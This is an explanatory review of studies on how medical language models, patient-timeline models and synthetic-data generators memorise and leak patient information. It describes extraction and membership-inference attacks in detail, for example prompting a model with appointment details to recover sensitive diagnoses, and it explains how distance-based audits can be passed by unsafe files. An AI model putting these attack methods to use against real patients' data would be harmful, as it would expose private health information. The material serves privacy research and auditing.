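Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, a general model from Meta, to list the diagnoses of patients admitted through the emergency department. They used 10,000 Yale records that still contained identifiers. Fine-tuning raised the share of patients the model diagnosed correctly at the first attempt from 48.6% to 54.8%, so hospitals have a good reason to do this. The researchers then searched the model's 10,000 outputs with software that detects identifiers and checked each hit against the patient's record. They found that the model had reproduced 3,192 identifying details (2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations).

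That number is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used a broad definition that includes doctors' names, and their invented example of a reproduced name is a doctor's signature on a report. A model could easily learn the name of a radiologist who signs thousands of reports, which would not identify any patient. They did not count patients' names separately. They also did not give the same count for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many ages or dates the model copied from the opening it was given.

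The team also read 200 outputs, chosen from those that overlapped noticeably with the original records, and found 98 sensitive details outside the usual lists of identifiers. These included 32 mentions of who had given the medical history, such as a daughter, 29 laboratory or similar findings, and 19 histories of alcohol, drug or tobacco use. Because the team selected outputs that overlapped with the records, these counts don't show how common such details are across all outputs. The team also found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, but 23 were the patient's sex, which Safe Harbor allows hospitals to keep.

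Even the shortest openings, perhaps 35 words long, would have to come from real notes, which most outsiders do not have. If an outsider let the model write freely, they would not know which patient any real passage it produced described.

### What further training leaves behind

Later training does not necessarily overwrite memorised text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Meditron on medical exam questions, then gave it 500-token openings from the clinical guidelines it was originally trained on. It reproduced mostly the same passages as before. Of the passages that either version reproduced, 87% were reproduced by both, which means that about 93% of what the model had repeated before fine-tuning still appeared afterwards. With shorter openings, the overlap between the two versions was 62% to 72%, and for abstracts of medical papers it was 50% to 76%.

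The 87% figure also appears in the abstract of *Memorization in large language models in medicine*, the version that *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. The counts of identifiers come from the preprint. The 87% figure concerns published guidelines, some of which appear in many near-identical copies, so it is only indirect evidence about patients' notes.

Li and colleagues class memorisation as beneficial, uninformative or harmful. It is beneficial when a model recalls something medically useful, such as the instruction to ask about earlier allergic reactions before giving the antibiotic cefepime. It is uninformative when a model repeats boilerplate, such as one website's disclaimer that turned up 192 times in the passages they read. Harmful memorisation includes a patient's history of drug use, and also the answer options of exam questions, because memorising them inflates the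 model's exam score. A single page of Joan Pettifer's notes could contain material of all three kinds: standard advice on insulin, a list of normal findings and her hepatitis C.

### Templates and copied notes

Li and colleagues compared each model with one that lacked the medical training, but did not compare training patients with held-out patients. A model trained on 10,000 Yale records will have learned how Yale's doctors write, and might reproduce 30 tokens of a note outside its training data. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in two fine-tuned models, which often completed a question correctly from a long opening, whether or not the question was in their training data.

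In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured how much memorised text is boilerplate. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of 192 American family practices. The notes contained names, and training made three passes through them. When the researchers prompted the model with details of a patient's latest appointment, 36% of the tokens it copied from that patient's notes were template text, such as headings and lines like "negative for chest pain". In the section that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. Of the copied passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes.

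Doctors often start a new note by copying the last one, so the training data may contain the same description of a patient many times. Of the copied passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Deleting exact duplicates would not remove all of this repetition, because doctors edit what they copy. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that a near-duplicate can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact duplicate, and that the usual programs for removing duplicates leave near-duplicates in place.

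### How much the attacker must know

Ronaghi and colleagues also varied what the attacker knows about the patient. Unlike Li's attacker, theirs doesn't need to supply the start of a note's clinical text, though they also tested an attacker who does. They asked the model to write a note about the patient and checked whether it disclosed one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, abortion and HIV. For each diagnosis they tested 200 patients from the training data and 200 held-out patients, about half of whom had the diagnosis, and matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes.

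| What the attacker knows | Average AUC, training patients | Average gain over held-out patients | AUC for abortion | AUC for HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

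The model revealed almost nothing when prompted with facts that an acquaintance could find on social media, but a great deal when prompted with the details on an appointment reminder. It revealed more about patients in its training data than about held-out patients, and the size of the difference shows that most of the leak came from memorisation. With the appointment details, 96% of the notes the model wrote contained text copied from the patient's own notes, drawn on average from nearly three different visits. A relative who opened Joan's post could make this attack without knowing anything about her health.

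The AUCs cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, on average about a third of them for abortion and for HIV, so an attacker would often learn nothing. When the model attributed HIV to a patient from appointment details, it was right every time, but nearly half of the patients in that test had HIV, compared with about 1% in the training data as a whole. At that rate, if the model wrongly attributed HIV to one in every hundred patients without it, at least as many of its attributions would be wrong as right.

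The researchers also trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to get an upper bound on the harm. They used GPT-5 to judge the outputs, but it often inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. A person therefore reviewed all 1,084 outputs it had marked positive on that basis and reversed 890 of them, because the uncorrected labels would have made the AUCs largely uninformative.

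### Notes with the names removed

De-identification removes or blurs the appointment details that made the prompts effective. If the practices had removed names, birth dates, visit dates, doctors and locations before training, a prompt made of those details would have had little to match. Ronaghi and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate the risk from de-identified notes. They add that a patient's job, family and medical history may still allow an attacker to recover sensitive facts, and leave the question for later work.

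An attacker would have to prompt such a model with clinical content, as Joan's neighbour did with Joan's fall and hip operation. Li's results on MIMIC-III show that this can extract real text when the prompt matches the opening of the note word for word. Neither team tested whether a neighbour's paraphrase would also work on de-identified notes.

Nemecek and colleagues attacked a model trained on de-identified records, but tested only for membership, meaning whether particular data had been used in training. The model, Llemr, answers questions about patients in MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. The researchers compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 others, assuming that the model would assign higher probability to the pairs it had been trained on. The AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and it was the same when the attacker had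 only a paraphrase. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs, the attack correctly flagged 1.5% of the training pairs.

This is close to guessing, but the attack was simple, of a type that performed badly on photographs in tests by Carlini and colleagues. A few patients could also be exposed even though the average is low. Other fine-tuned models have been more vulnerable. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* that membership attacks have reached AUCs near 0.9 on small fine-tuned models and about 0.5 on large models with diverse training data. They expect medical models to be among the more vulnerable, because hospitals often fine-tune on small, uniform datasets.

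A hospital can also create a risk by publishing de-identified notes while training its own model on the originals, because an attacker could prompt the model with a published note and ask it to fill in the name. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tried this on 26,306 real discharge summaries from a Munich orthopaedic department. They fine-tuned seven models to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, then gave each model the text just before a name and let it continue.

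The models supplied very few names correctly, and only two of the seven did better after fine-tuning on the summaries than before. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 13 correct names to 8, and the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 51 to 40. A model that has never seen the summaries can still get a name right if the name is common or appears earlier in the prompt, so without this comparison all 40 could have been mistaken for leaks. The low number of correct names may be partly because the names appeared only in the text the models read, and never in the plans they learned to write, whereas Ronaghi's model learned to predict every word of the notes, including names.

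Better attacks may recover more identifying information. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, added invented email addresses, cities and birth dates to medical and legal conversations and fine-tuned models on them. Their attacker knows the person's name and may also know a summary of the symptoms or the whole conversation with the identifiers blanked out. To find a birth date, the attacker collects plausible dates from the model and compares each date's probability after a prompt about the target with its probability after a neutral prompt such as "The date of birth is". This avoids favouring dates that are common in general. Even limited knowledge of the context substantially raised the attacker's success. The attack needs token probabilities from the model, which many public chatbots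 do not provide.

### Names that the software misses

De-identification of free text relies on software that makes mistakes. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ran 15 detection programs on 400 German discharge letters. When they replaced every word flagged by any of 13 of the programs, one of 2,800 mentions of a person remained. Counting every type of identifier the programs were meant to replace, 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one. Dates were not among those types, so a hospital releasing the letters would have to shift the dates separately.

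The thirteen programs combined also altered about 13% of the words that identified nobody. Smaller combinations trade accuracy for speed. The most sensitive set of three programs missed 0.8% of identifying words and took 58 seconds per letter, while a fast set missed 11% and took 0.3 seconds. A hospital processing a million letters on one computer would need nearly two years with the first set and three and a half days with the second.

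Maier's (2026) blog post *The Text Beside the Image* concludes that with enough detectors the pseudonymisation of clinical text "has become very safe". This is reasonable for names in German letters, except that the real names had already been removed from the letters and the researchers inserted artificial ones, which vary less than the nicknames, initials and misspellings in real notes. In 1,268 English court judgments with real names, the same thirteen detectors left a name in 47, or 3.7%. They found 99% of the words that name people in English news and similar texts, but only 88% in Arabic ones.

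Even a small miss rate can leave many names in a large training set. One letter in 400 with a missed name would mean 250 in 100,000, although the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 1,400 because this rate is based on a single miss. A missed name leaks only if the model memorises that passage and somebody extracts it. If a model repeated parts of 15% of its notes, as Me-LLaMA did, about 38 of the 250 letters would be at risk. Fewer would leak, because the repeated part would have to include the name.

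Clinical notes can contain identifying clues that de-identification software does not look for. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* (2020) trained a text generator on psychiatric records after its researchers had removed the identifiers and the rarest words. They still worried about phrases such as "the accident was widely reported in the press". Software that searches for names and addresses would not delete that phrase, but someone could use it to find the patient's name in a newspaper archive, much as Sweeney did with the Washington hospital records.

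## Memorisation tests on patient-timeline models

Patient-timeline models learn from coded events instead of sentences, so they cannot output a surname that de-identification software missed. They are trained to continue a patient's medical history, and two research groups have tested whether the continuation ever comes from an individual patient's record. Both groups used models trained on MIMIC-IV, the records of one Boston hospital.

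### From a record to a sequence of tokens

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* how they turned patients' histories into tokens for Comet, a family of models built by Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems. The table shows an invented timeline for Joan Pettifer in a simplified version of their scheme.

| Event | Tokens |
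|---|---|
| Woman of 68, first record in 2019 | Female · aged 65–69 · 45–49 years after 1970 |
| Emergency visit after a fall | Emergency start · emergency medicine · fall |
| Type 2 diabetes (E11.9) | E11 · 9 |
| High blood glucose | Glucose test · top tenth |
| Insulin (A10AB01) | A10 · AB · 01 |
| Joan goes home | Emergency end |
| Three weeks pass | 2–4 weeks |
| Admission for a hip replacement | Inpatient start · orthopaedics · hip replacement |

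None of the 7,105 tokens in Comet's vocabulary stands for a name, an address or an exact date. Long codes are split into several tokens, so the model can learn what all E11 codes have in common. Each laboratory result is recorded as one of ten bands, each holding a tenth of all results for that test. The time between events is recorded as one of a few ranges.

Given Joan's 18 tokens, the model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then adds it to the sequence and repeats. To estimate a risk, Comet's developers draw many continuations of the same history. If 6 of 60 continuations include a stroke within two years, the predicted risk is 10%.

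### Memory or medical regularity

Suppose the model continues Joan's timeline with a blood count, a painkiller and another high glucose result. All three may match her real record, but they would also match the records of most people with diabetes who have a hip replaced.

Events that a patient has had before are especially easy to predict. In *Foresight*, Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024) tested a timeline model on patients of King's College Hospital in London whose records they had kept out of training. The model's first guess came true within 30 days 83% of the time when the next event was a repeat, and 43% of the time when it was new. The scoring made prediction easier by restricting the guesses to the right type of event and to repeats or new events as appropriate, but the results still show that a model can often be right about someone whose records it has never seen.

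Longer prompts improve predictions for everyone, and even a rare diagnosis drawn at random will sometimes be right.

### Six tests of EHRMamba2

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, which can forecast events and turn a patient's history into an embedding, or list of numbers. They gave the attacker either no information, the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record.

One test measured how closely the model could recreate a patient's history. For 3,000 training patients, the team generated many 100-code continuations and measured their distance from the real ones. Two similar antibiotics count as close, and each hour of difference in the timing of events adds to the distance. The continuations came closer to the real ones as the attacker supplied more codes, but the closest matches were short runs of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.

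In a second test, the researchers looked for sensitive diagnoses. They removed codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt and flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations included that diagnosis.

| Diagnosis group | Patients who have it | AUC, age only | AUC, 10 codes | AUC, 50 codes | Correct flags with 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections such as HIV and hepatitis | 5% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 23 of 56 |
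| Substance abuse | 7% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 162 of 281 |
| Mental illness | 6% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 202 of 280 |

The paper calls the counts of 23, 162 and 202 "positive predictions", but they match its precision and recall figures only if they are true positives. The totals in the last column are based on that interpretation.

With age alone, the model flagged nobody for mental illness. With 50 codes, about 72% of the patients it flagged had such a diagnosis, far above the 6% of all patients who do, but it found only 11% of them. An attacker could learn something from this, but the paper gives no matching figures for held-out patients, so the rise from 10 to 50 codes could be entirely due to better clinical prediction.

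Tonekaboni and colleagues accept that many correct flags are not memorisation, and they examined individual cases. In one, the prompt contained a very low count of CD8 immune cells and the model predicted HIV, which they regard as reasonable inference. In another, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had a short emergency visit, and 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse. They considered this suspicious because they saw nothing in the prompt that pointed to alcohol. But doctors suspect alcohol when a middle-aged person keeps falling, so the model could have learned the association from other patients.

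To test whether the model had memorised a patient's sensitive diagnosis, the researchers changed only the patient's age in the prompt. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have tied it to one person. In the two cases the paper describes in most detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model still predicted the diagnosis at similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern. The method worked on a toy model in which the researchers had planted a memorised sequence. That sequence produced a rare digit every time, and changing its first digit cut this to about 2.5% of the time.

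Real memorisation could be harder to detect this way. If a model recognised Joan by her fall, her hip operation and the three weeks between them, adding a year to her age might not change its output.

### Rare conditions, older patients and embeddings

The team also tried prompts consisting of an age and a diagnosis or procedure that occurs only once in the training data. Two of these codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, gave high scores for a sensitive diagnosis. But sedative dependence is a form of substance abuse and a manic episode is a mental illness, so an attacker who could enter either code would already know the sensitive information. A more revealing test would start from a rare but harmless condition and look for an unrelated sensitive one.

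Among patients over 85, who made up about 5% of the dataset, the model correctly flagged no one at any prompt length, and its AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.57. This is mildly reassuring, but under 1% of these patients had a substance abuse diagnosis in the tests with 10 to 50 codes, so there were few cases to find.

The remaining tests found little evidence of memorisation. A classifier trained to read sensitive diagnoses from the embeddings had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57. A membership attack based on the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities gave slightly higher scores to patients in the training data, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with 1,024 tokens of each patient's history.

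The paper identifies suspicious predictions but does not confirm that any came from memorisation. Co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi argues in Ouyang's *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk* that if an attacker needs the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests, "there is very little risk of harm", because such a person already has the protected data. This is right for someone who holds the whole record, but less convincing for someone with only an old discharge summary, such as a former partner who wants to learn of later diagnoses.

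### Tests with held-out patients

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and held out 28,560 others. The model uses the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Every test compared training patients with held-out patients. They tested the model early in training, at the point where it predicted new patients best, and at the end of four days of training.

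The first experiment measured how well the model could reconstruct patient histories. The researchers took 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients with at least 500 tokens each, gave the model up to 400 tokens of a history, and had it predict the next 100 by always choosing the most likely token. Accuracy rose with longer prompts for both groups. It was higher for training patients only at the two later stages with prompts of 320 to 400 tokens, and by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

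The second experiment used 600 patients with depression, 300 from the training set and 300 held out. To test whether an attacker who knows only enough to single out a patient could extract the diagnosis, the researchers gave the model the shortest opening of each patient's timeline that no other training patient shared. They drew 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens for each patient and counted how many included depression.

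| Patients | Training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| With depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without depression | 11.0% | 12.0% |

These figures are from the stage when the model predicted best. It mentioned depression more often for patients who had it, but whether they were in the training data made no clear difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between training and held-out patients with depression runs from −2.6 to +1.6 points, so a small excess among training patients is possible.

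Stibbe and colleagues point out that the prompts were deliberately short and that depression may appear too late in a history for the continuation to reach it. About a third of the dataset's patients with depression had no depression diagnosis in their first 1,000 tokens. They chose depression because it is common, at 12% of patients, which could make it easier to extract. But memorising a diagnosis helps a model more when it could not otherwise predict it, so a rare diagnosis might have given a different result.

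### The random marker

The third experiment uses canaries, which are markers that a model cannot predict from medical knowledge. Stibbe and colleagues added marker A or marker B, chosen at random, to the end of each patient's timeline, then trained a second model on the same patients.

If π is the probability the model gives to the patient's true marker when choosing between the two, the score is

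μ = 2π − 1.

A model that has learned nothing gives the true marker a probability of 0.5 on average, for a score of 0. A model that is certain of the true marker scores 1. The best-performing model had a mean score of 0.008 on its training patients, which means it gave the true marker an average probability of (1 + 0.008) / 2 = 0.504.

| Model | AUC, training patients | Average probability of true marker, training patients | AUC, held-out patients |
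|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.501 | 0.503 |
| Best at predicting | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| End of training | 0.548 | 0.504 | 0.498 |
| Overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.500 |

The model retained something, since chance would very rarely produce an AUC of 0.549 with so many patients. But what it retained would be nearly useless to an attacker. At the best stage, the model had a preference above 55% for the true marker in 30,529 patients and for the wrong one in 22,311. An attacker who trusted all of these preferences would be right 58% of the time. Only two of the 228,508 patients had a preference above 75%, and one of those was for the wrong marker.

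The researchers deliberately overfitted a model to 1,000 patients, which showed that the test can detect strong memorisation. The results also show why an attacker can't rely on a model's confidence. For 81% of the held-out patients, whose markers it had never seen, the model assigned more than 75% probability to one of the markers, and in about half of those cases it was the wrong marker.

Adding the markers hardly changed the model's predictions, so Stibbe and colleagues think the result is a fair indication of memorisation in the original model. They caution that the result does not directly show that clinical information leaks. It could also understate the risk for rare diagnoses. Without memorisation, the model's loss is ln 2 (about 0.7) on a two-way marker and ln 10,000 (about 9.2) on a diagnosis it gives a probability of 1 in 10,000, so training pushes the model much harder to memorise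 the diagnosis.

### What both studies could have missed

Neither study found reliable leakage of an individual's history. The second study provides stronger evidence because it used held-out patients and random markers. The membership attack by Nemecek and colleagues was similarly weak against Llemr, which also processes histories as sequences of coded events.

The prompts may have been too short to trigger memorised data. Tonekaboni and colleagues supplied at most 50 codes when looking for sensitive diagnoses, and the depression prompts were as short as possible. In Li and colleagues' tests on clinical notes, longer prompts extracted much more text, though part of the increase also appeared in a general model. The prompts in both timeline studies followed the order of the record, whereas someone such as a neighbour might know only a few scattered events and rough dates. Nobody has reported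 how a timeline model responds to prompts based on that kind of knowledge.

The averages could also hide a few exposed patients. Suppose a model normally predicts half of the next 100 tokens correctly. If it had memorised 40 of the 3,000 training patients perfectly and the rest not at all, its average accuracy would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, roughly the gap Stibbe and colleagues found. Their paper doesn't report reconstruction for each patient, so it cannot rule this out. The marker scores cover every patient and show no such group, but they measure whether the model retained a marker, not whether it retained a patient's history.

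Knolle and colleagues found highly exposed patients in diagnostic models by training 200 models for each dataset. Stibbe's team trained for four days, so training 200 such models one after another on the same equipment would take about 800 days. A first step requiring less computation would be to publish the reconstruction gap for the most extreme patients.

Both groups also relied on one hospital's records, which omit care received elsewhere and so leave an acquaintance fewer events to recognise. The results may not apply to linked records from many hospitals, or to a specialist clinic with only a few thousand patients. A model trained on such a clinic's records might behave more like the overfitted one.

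### Much larger timeline models

Developers have trained timeline models on far more people than either study covered. Epic's Cosmos dataset pools de-identified records from 310 health systems. The Comet models use 118 million of its patients, a tenth of them held out for testing. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a much smaller model trained on UK Biobank participants. The number of parameters per patient roughly indicates each model's capacity to memorise.

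| Model | Training patients | Parameters | Parameters per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stibbe's overfitted model | 1,000 | 49.5 million | 49,500 |
| Stibbe's main model | 228,508 | 49.5 million | 217 |
| Largest Comet model | About 106 million | 1 billion | 9 |
| Delphi-2M | 402,799 | 2.2 million | 5 |

Comet's histories average about 1,280 tokens, almost the same as in MIMIC-IV, so it is reasonable to compare those models. The comparison suggests that Comet has less capacity to store a typical patient's history than the model that retained almost nothing. But a billion parameters could still store many unusual histories. The largest Comet model also processed 1.7 trillion tokens in training, equivalent to 12 to 13 passes through the training patients' data, and repeated passes increase memorisation.

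Waxler and colleagues evaluated Comet on 78 medical and administrative tasks. They do not mention memorisation in their limitations or plans for future work, although they already have the held-out patients needed to test for it. Epic restricts Cosmos data and the tools built on it to health systems that contribute records, which limits who could attempt an attack.

Shmatko and colleagues generated artificial histories starting from birth and found them no more similar to the training data than real histories from held-out participants were. This is evidence about synthetic records, but it doesn't show what an attacker could learn by prompting the model with part of a real person's history.

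The original Foresight model was trained on records of patients from two London trusts and an American hospital. Kraljevic and colleagues removed from the data every medical concept that occurred fewer than 100 times, partly because rare ones could identify patients. This stops the model from outputting a very rare diagnosis, but also from predicting one, a limitation they acknowledge. Common events can still form a unique sequence, and they report no memorisation test. They also put a web application online where users can enter a timeline and see the model's forecasts.

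A later version of Foresight uses records of 57 million people in England and runs inside a secure NHS environment open only to approved researchers. According to DESIblitz, the model's developers had not tested it for memorisation but were considering it. The article quotes Sam Smith of the campaign group medConfidential, who said that the model "almost certainly has patient data embedded in it". He may be right about some patients, but without a test neither he nor the developers could say how many. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes the current data as "broad but shallow" and says the researchers would like to add blood tests, scans and clinicians' notes. Those additions would make each person's history more distinctive, so a test of the present version would not establish the risk from the next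 one.

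## Audits of synthetic records and images

A hospital that does not want outsiders to query a patient-timeline model can use it to generate complete histories of people who don't exist, and publish those instead. It can also publish synthetic admissions tables or X-rays. None of the published records belongs to a real patient, so in principle an attacker has no record to link to a name. Health agencies already publish such data. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists synthetic Covid-19 records from the United States, heart disease records from Britain, hospital claims from France and birth records from Israel.

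Synthetic records can leak patient information because the generator learned from real patients' records and can copy them. If it has memorised Joan Pettifer's record, it may reproduce it among the invented ones, including her fall, hip operation and hepatitis C. A generator that copied every training record would produce very realistic data without protecting any patient's privacy.

Some data that publishers call synthetic are mostly real. As the review *Anonymization* explains, partially synthetic data keep each person's original record and replace only the values that the holder considers sensitive. An attacker can look for a person in such a file much as they would in a de-identified one. Unless stated otherwise, the rest of this section covers fully synthetic data, in which the generator invents every value.

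### Copies of scans

Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, measured how often image generators copy their training images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computing. The team trained latent diffusion models on knee MRI scans, brain MRI scans, X-rays, and small blocks from CT scans around deposits in the heart's arteries. Each model then generated as many images as it had trained on.

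A copy may be rotated or slightly brighter than the original, so comparing pixels would miss it. The researchers looked for copies in four steps:

1. They trained a separate network to turn each image into a short list of numbers. Altered versions of one image get similar numbers, and different images get dissimilar ones.
2. For each training image, they found the most similar real image among those held out from training.
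3. They set a threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded.
4. They counted a training image as memorised if its most similar artificial image was above the threshold.

The table gives the results for MONAI, the better of the two diffusion programs tested. The last two columns come from models trained with augmentation, which randomly flips and slightly rotates the training images.

| Images | Number in training | Training images memorised | Artificial images that were copies | Memorised, with augmentation | Copies, with augmentation |
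|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artery CT blocks | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% | 76.3% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% | 61.5% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% | 7.3% |

Averaged over both programs and all the datasets, the models memorised 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the artificial images were copies. The second figure is higher because a model can copy the same patient's image several times.

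The threshold guarantees some false alarms. When Dar and colleagues ran the method on images that the models had not trained on, it flagged 5.9% of the X-rays and 2.2% of the brain scans. Subtracting the false alarms leaves about 27 of the 32.6 percentage points for X-rays as real memorisation. Augmentation brought the X-ray figure down to roughly the false alarm rate.

Most of the copied X-rays were not exact copies. Two radiologists each graded 50 of them, and each judged that six were not copies at all. They classed 38 and 31 respectively as copies with small differences, such as a missing blood vessel, and the other 6 and 13 as exact copies. The artery blocks were closer matches, with 16 and 22 exact copies out of 25.

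A synthetic image that differs slightly from a patient's real one may still identify the patient. Packhäuser's network recognised people by their ribs and lungs, and an attacker with a named X-ray could use a similar network to search a synthetic collection for a match. Dar and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Their models generated images without diagnoses, so the attacker would learn only what the image showed.

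Longer training increased copying, and smaller models copied less on every dataset except the tiny artery one. Increasing the number of X-rays from 5,000 to 20,000, with the same number of passes through the data, reduced the memorised share from about 54% to 18% but raised the number of memorised patients from 2,700 to 3,500. Keeping the total amount of training fixed instead cut the share to 5.7% at 20,000 images.

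A generative adversarial network (GAN), another kind of generator, produced X-rays that the radiologists rated almost as highly, with no copies beyond the false alarms. A model can therefore generate realistic X-rays without copying. The GAN's three-dimensional scans were unrealistic, however, and augmentation also made the artificial brain scans unrealistic.

The results are strong evidence about generators trained on a few hundred or a few thousand images, the number many hospitals have. They do not show which patients a model copies, though Dar and colleagues suspect it copies the rare cases. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* gives this a little support. Its artificial tumours resembled training examples more closely than its artificial healthy anatomy did, probably because each tumour has its own shape and location.

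### Unusual patients in tables

A synthetic table can expose a patient even if none of its rows copies a real record. *Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) tested this on Texas hospital records and census records by adapting the shadow-model attack to synthetic data generators. The attacker has one person's full record, 10,000 similar records and the data holder's generator. The attacker uses these to train a classifier to tell synthetic files made with that person's record from files made without it, based on summaries such as averages and counts. The attacker then sees one published file of 1,000 synthetic records and guesses whether the person was in the data used to generate it.

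For five randomly chosen people, the attack did little better than guessing. The researchers also picked five patients from the Texas data with very high bills or unusually severe illness. For four of them, the attacker was right more than 60% of the time on average over three types of generator. For one patient, with a generator called CTGAN, the attacker was almost always right.

One extreme value can be enough to expose a patient, because some of the generators set the range of each column from the real data. A single patient with an enormous bill stretched the range of the synthetic bills. Stadler and colleagues found this fault in two generators that were supposed to provide differential privacy. At an epsilon of 0.1, the guarantee should have kept the attacker's success rate below about 55%, but it was over 95% for two of the five patients.

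The team corrected the programs by taking the ranges from another year's records. This mostly stopped the leak but badly distorted the data. The average accommodation charge was $9,000 to $11,000 in the real records and $218,000 to $232,000 in the output of one generator without differential privacy. When the team went back to setting the ranges from the hospital's own patients, the error fell to about $9,000, still almost as large as the charge, and three of the five unusual patients were left highly exposed.

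Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offer no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older methods, but their own comparison is more mixed. They de-identified the Texas data with a procedure, based on one from NHS England, that merges categories, caps extreme values and deletes rare rows. It protected two of the five unusual patients almost completely and the other three hardly at all. Synthetic data protected those three better, though far from fully, and protected one of the other two worse. Their stronger argument is that a data holder could not have predicted who would be protected without running the attacks.

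Five hand-picked patients also cannot show how common the problem is. Zhang, Yan and Malin (2022) found in *Membership inference attacks against synthetic health data* that partially synthetic records were very vulnerable to membership attacks, but fully synthetic records were only slightly vulnerable in most cases. This is compatible with Stadler's study, in which randomly chosen people were also well protected.

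### How an unsafe file passes the usual check

Few data holders run attacks like these, which can require training hundreds of generators. The common shortcut is to measure the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) found that all twelve of the synthetic data software companies they examined used checks or filters based on similarity, and five did not offer differential privacy.

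In the usual audit, synthetic records pass if they are no closer to the training records than held-out patients' records are. This comparison is sensible because ordinary patients resemble one another, so some closeness is harmless. But the test normally compares only the 5th percentile of each set of distances, which for 1,000 records is the 50th smallest.

Suppose each record has 20 details, and an artificial patient's distance is the number of details that differ from the nearest training record. Forty of the 1,000 artificial patients are real people with one detail changed. Joan, for example, appears with a birth year of 1952 instead of 1951.

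| Details that differ from the nearest training record | Held-out patients | Artificial patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 940 | 960 |

The 50th closest held-out patient differs by two details and the 50th closest artificial patient by three, so the file passes. The file also passes a second common test, which counts exact matches, because there are none.

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) instead proposes measuring the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training patient than to a held-out one, which should be near 50%. If the other 960 records split evenly, the share here is (40 + 480) / 1,000, or 52%, which is close enough to 50% to raise little concern. The paper also warns against deleting exact matches from the output, because someone who generated enough data could notice that one plausible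 record never appeared and infer that it belonged to a real patient.

In *The DCR Delusion* (DCR stands for "distance to closest record"), Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic data that passes distance tests is still vulnerable to membership attacks. They generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets from census and bank records using three types of generator. In seven of nine combinations of data and generator, every dataset passed the distance test, the exact-match test and a third, similar test. Membership attacks on those datasets, aimed at unusual people, often had AUCs of 0.6 or more, and some exceeded 0.8. The few datasets that failed the tests were no more vulnerable than the ones that passed.

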